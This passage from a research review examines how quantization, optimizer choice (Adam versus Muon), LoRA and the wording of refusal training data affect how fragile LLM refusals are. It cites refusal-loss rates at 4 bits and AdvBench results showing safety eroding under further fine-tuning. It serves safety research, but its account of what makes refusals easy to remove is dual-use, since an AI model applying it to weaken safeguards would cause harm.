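| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.6% | 91.9% | 0.2% | 3.7 → 4.1 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 50.0% | 89.9% | 5.4% | 5.3 → 5.5 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 100% | 94.8% | 1.8% | 4.6 → 4.7 |

The paper reports 99.4% for the larger Qwen model in the 200-prompt test, but the loss rates in the same row (69.4% with a shared scale and 5.6% with separate scales) give 91.9%.

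The difference between the Yi models nearly disappears in the larger test. The original 100% for Yi 34B was based on only four lost refusals, and the paper lists the model's most sensitive layer as 27 in one table and 32 in another. The Qwen difference is much better supported, because it appears in both tests and is based on dozens of lost refusals.

The Qwen pair therefore suggests that neither a shared design nor a shared recipe is enough to determine PCR. Architecture in a broader sense could still matter, since the larger model has 80 layers instead of 28. The developer may also have used different post-training for the two model sizes.

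Pre-training is another possible source of the difference. At 4 bits, the smaller Qwen model could no longer predict ordinary text, while the larger one was barely affected. The smaller model's keys and values must be unusually sensitive to rounding in general, not only when it refuses. Outliers from pre-training probably persist through instruction tuning, so they could explain this sensitivity without any contribution from safety training. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because according to one appendix the 72B runs used a separate scale for each channel, which would have reduced the rounding error.

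Comparing models from different developers comes closer to holding architecture constant. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 4,096 residual channels and eight key-value heads per layer. Layer 3 is the most sensitive in both, and their PCR values are similar, at 76.9% and 70.0%. But when the researchers rounded only that layer, Mistral lost 22.3% of its refusals on AdvBench and Llama lost 3.1%. The shared design may have influenced where the models are sensitive, while their training made one far more fragile. This is only one pair, so the matching layer could be a coincidence, and the models differ in pre-training as well as post-training.

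How fragile refusal is seems to depend partly on how firmly a model refuses. Mistral 7B refused 63.1% of the AdvBench requests at 16 bits and lost 15.2% of those refusals at 4 bits. Mixtral refused 72.7% and lost 10.6%, while Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B each refused about 99% and lost 0.2%. The rank correlation between the refusal rate and the share of refusals lost is about −0.85, excluding Qwen2.5 7B, whose language ability collapsed. A model that refuses only some harmful requests probably has more refusals close to the borderline, where a small disturbance can reverse them. Developers set that borderline largely through post-training, so they can make refusal more or less fragile without moving it to different channels.

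### Changing the optimizer for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also uses an optimizer, so Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes matters during post-training too. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) tested what happens when the optimizer changes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained two 561-million-parameter language models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, then fine-tuned both models on Wikipedia text with each optimizer.

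They updated all the weights in some runs and trained only small LoRA additions to the frozen weights in others. The table shows the best perplexity over several learning rates, as a fraction of the model's perplexity before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | Model pre-trained with Adam | Model pre-trained with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Adam | 0.710 | 0.739 |
| All weights, Muon | 0.719 | 0.716 |
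| LoRA, Adam | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.723 | 0.719 |

Keeping the original optimizer worked better in both cases, but the differences were small, and LoRA reduced them. The difference was larger when Qu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B, an Adam-trained model, on mathematics problems. Updating all the weights gave 61.7% accuracy with Adam and 57.4% with Muon, while LoRA gave 59.6% with either. On commonsense questions, the choice of optimizer made no difference.

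A mismatched optimizer also lowered the best learning rate. Qu and colleagues conclude that mismatched updates disrupt what the model learned in pre-training, and that limiting the updates reduces this disruption. They measured perplexity and task accuracy, but not refusal. If the disruption extends to safety behaviour, fine-tuning an Adam-trained chat model with Muon could weaken its refusals more than fine-tuning it with Adam.

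Their theory has a more direct bearing on channels. They consider one matrix W that must turn a single input x into a target y, starting from zero. As a simple stand-in for Adam, they use an optimizer that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. With steps that shrink slowly enough, the two optimizers reach different solutions:

Sign-based: W = y × sign(x)ᵀ ÷ (sum of the absolute entries of x)

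Muon: W = y × xᵀ ÷ (sum of the squared entries of x)

Suppose x is (10, 1), so the first channel is an outlier, and the target is 11. The sign-based optimizer reaches the weights (1, 1), while Muon reaches about (1.09, 0.11). Both produce 11, but the outlier channel contributes 91% of it with the sign-based optimizer and 99% with Muon. Muon doesn't favour any axis, but its weights here are proportional to the input, which already has a dominant channel.

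Switching to Muon for post-training could therefore make a new behaviour rely more on existing outlier channels, even though using Muon from the start helps prevent outliers. This is an inference from a problem with one matrix and one example. In a full model, normalization scales may shrink an outlier before it reaches any matrix.

The optimizers also differ in how they distribute an update across output channels. Suppose one example's gradient at two output channels is (7, 1). Muon's first step, without momentum from earlier examples, changes the two outputs in the ratio 7 to 1, whereas Adam's first step changes them equally. Adam therefore begins by spreading a new behaviour evenly over the channels it changes. This would be consistent with the nearly even refusal directions that Siu and colleagues measured, but so would any process that doesn't favour particular channels. Later steps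 could make the result less even, because Adam moves a weight further when its gradient keeps the same sign.

### The symmetry inside LoRA

Singh found that Adam breaks a symmetry within LoRA adapters. LoRA writes the change to a matrix as a product BA, where B has few columns, often eight, and A has the same number of rows. Rotating the internal coordinates that B and A share leaves the product unchanged, as with the two matrices in Singh's general test.

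Training usually starts with B set to zero and A drawn at random from a normal distribution. From this start, a single step of Adam gives the adapter and a rotated copy of it different products of B and A, while gradient descent and other rotation-equivariant optimizers keep the two products equal.

This does not show that Adam places refusal on particular residual channels, because the rotation affects only the adapter's internal coordinates. The random starting values of A have no preferred direction, so a rotated start is as likely as the original. Breaking this symmetry should therefore add variation between runs, much as a new random seed does. Adam could still treat residual channels differently through the outer dimensions of A and B, but that is separate from the effect Singh describes.

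### Muon and Adam features

The pre-training optimizer can also affect the model that post-training starts from. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained GPT-2-style models with 124 and 354 million parameters, using the same search to tune each optimizer's settings. The Muon models predicted corrupted text better than the Adam models and adapted better to new tasks. Their activations also had a higher effective rank, meaning they were spread more evenly over many directions.

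Effective rank does not change when the activations rotate, so it gives no information about individual channels. The corruption tests do not measure safety either, since a model that handles damaged text well may still comply with a jailbreak. Like the mismatch and LoRA results, these results are evidence about learning in general. They are a reason to test whether Muon changes where refusal is stored, but they do not test this directly.

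### Refusal as an unusual training target

Developers choose the optimizer and also the answers that a model learns to give. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that standard refusals are outliers among a model's answers. "Outlier" here means a kind of text, not a large channel. These refusals have a low probability under the original model and are nearly the same for every harmful request.

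They first compared answers to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the answers to ordinary instructions but more than 20% of the answers to harmful ones. In Llama 3 8B, half of the answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

They then fine-tuned a model on harmful prompts paired with one of three kinds of answer: a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer written for each prompt. They tracked how closely the model's output matched the intended text. Within about 100 steps, the model learned to reproduce both fixed answers almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts it had not seen, but its output continued to match the prompt-specific answers much less closely.

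The similarity between the two fixed answers shows that a model can learn a refusal in the same way as any constant sentence. The gap between fixed and prompt-specific answers is less informative, because a model can match a constant answer exactly on a new prompt, but there are many good ways to phrase a prompt-specific one.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradients that the different answers to four harmful prompts produce in Llama 3 8B. They measured only the gradients for the final matrix, which turns activations into token scores, and used cosine similarity to compare each one with the gradient for the fixed refusal.

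| Training answer | Loss | Gradient length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Prompt-specific safe answer | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The gradient for the fixed refusal was eight times as large as the one for the prompt-specific answers, so the first step of plain gradient descent would also be eight times as large. Adam largely removes such differences in size, so these figures do not show that fixed refusals cause larger weight changes in ordinary fine-tuning. The two kinds of answer also differ in length and content, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement can't separate these factors.

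The retention experiments are more useful. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on three safety datasets, using either fixed refusals or natural answers that explain why a request is harmful. They then continued fine-tuning and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to AdvBench requests.

| Safety dataset | Fixed refusals, before and after further training | Natural answers, before and after further training |
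|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| SorryBench | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on natural answers were safer at both stages. Part of their final advantage comes from their safer starting point, and with Do Not Answer their harmful rate rose slightly more than that of models trained on fixed refusals. But with all three datasets they lost a smaller share of their safe answers (42%, 67% and 39%) than the fixed-refusal models did (50%, 82% and 65%). Natural answers reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it, since most answers were harmful after the further training.

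Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to natural answers being closer to what the original model would write, which they measure with the original model's perplexity on the new answers. Perplexity doesn't explain all the results. With Do Not Answer, one variant of the fixed refusals had a perplexity of 8.5 and ended with 71% harmful answers, while another had a perplexity of only 3.1 and ended with 76%.

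The choice of training answers could also affect the geometry of refusal. If every harmful request has the same answer, one signal for harm is enough to trigger it. To explain the particular harm, the model also needs information about the request, which may involve more directions. The learning curves and retention rates don't show whether this happens or which channels carry the signal.

Researchers could still use models trained this way to test the workshop abstract's claim directly, because the models can share a base model and differ only in post-training. They could train several models with different random seeds on each kind of answer, compute the refusal direction in each model, and compare its weight on each channel. If the weights differed more between the two kinds of answer than between seeds, post-training would have changed where refusal is located. Otherwise, the choice of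 answers would have affected only how long refusal lasts.
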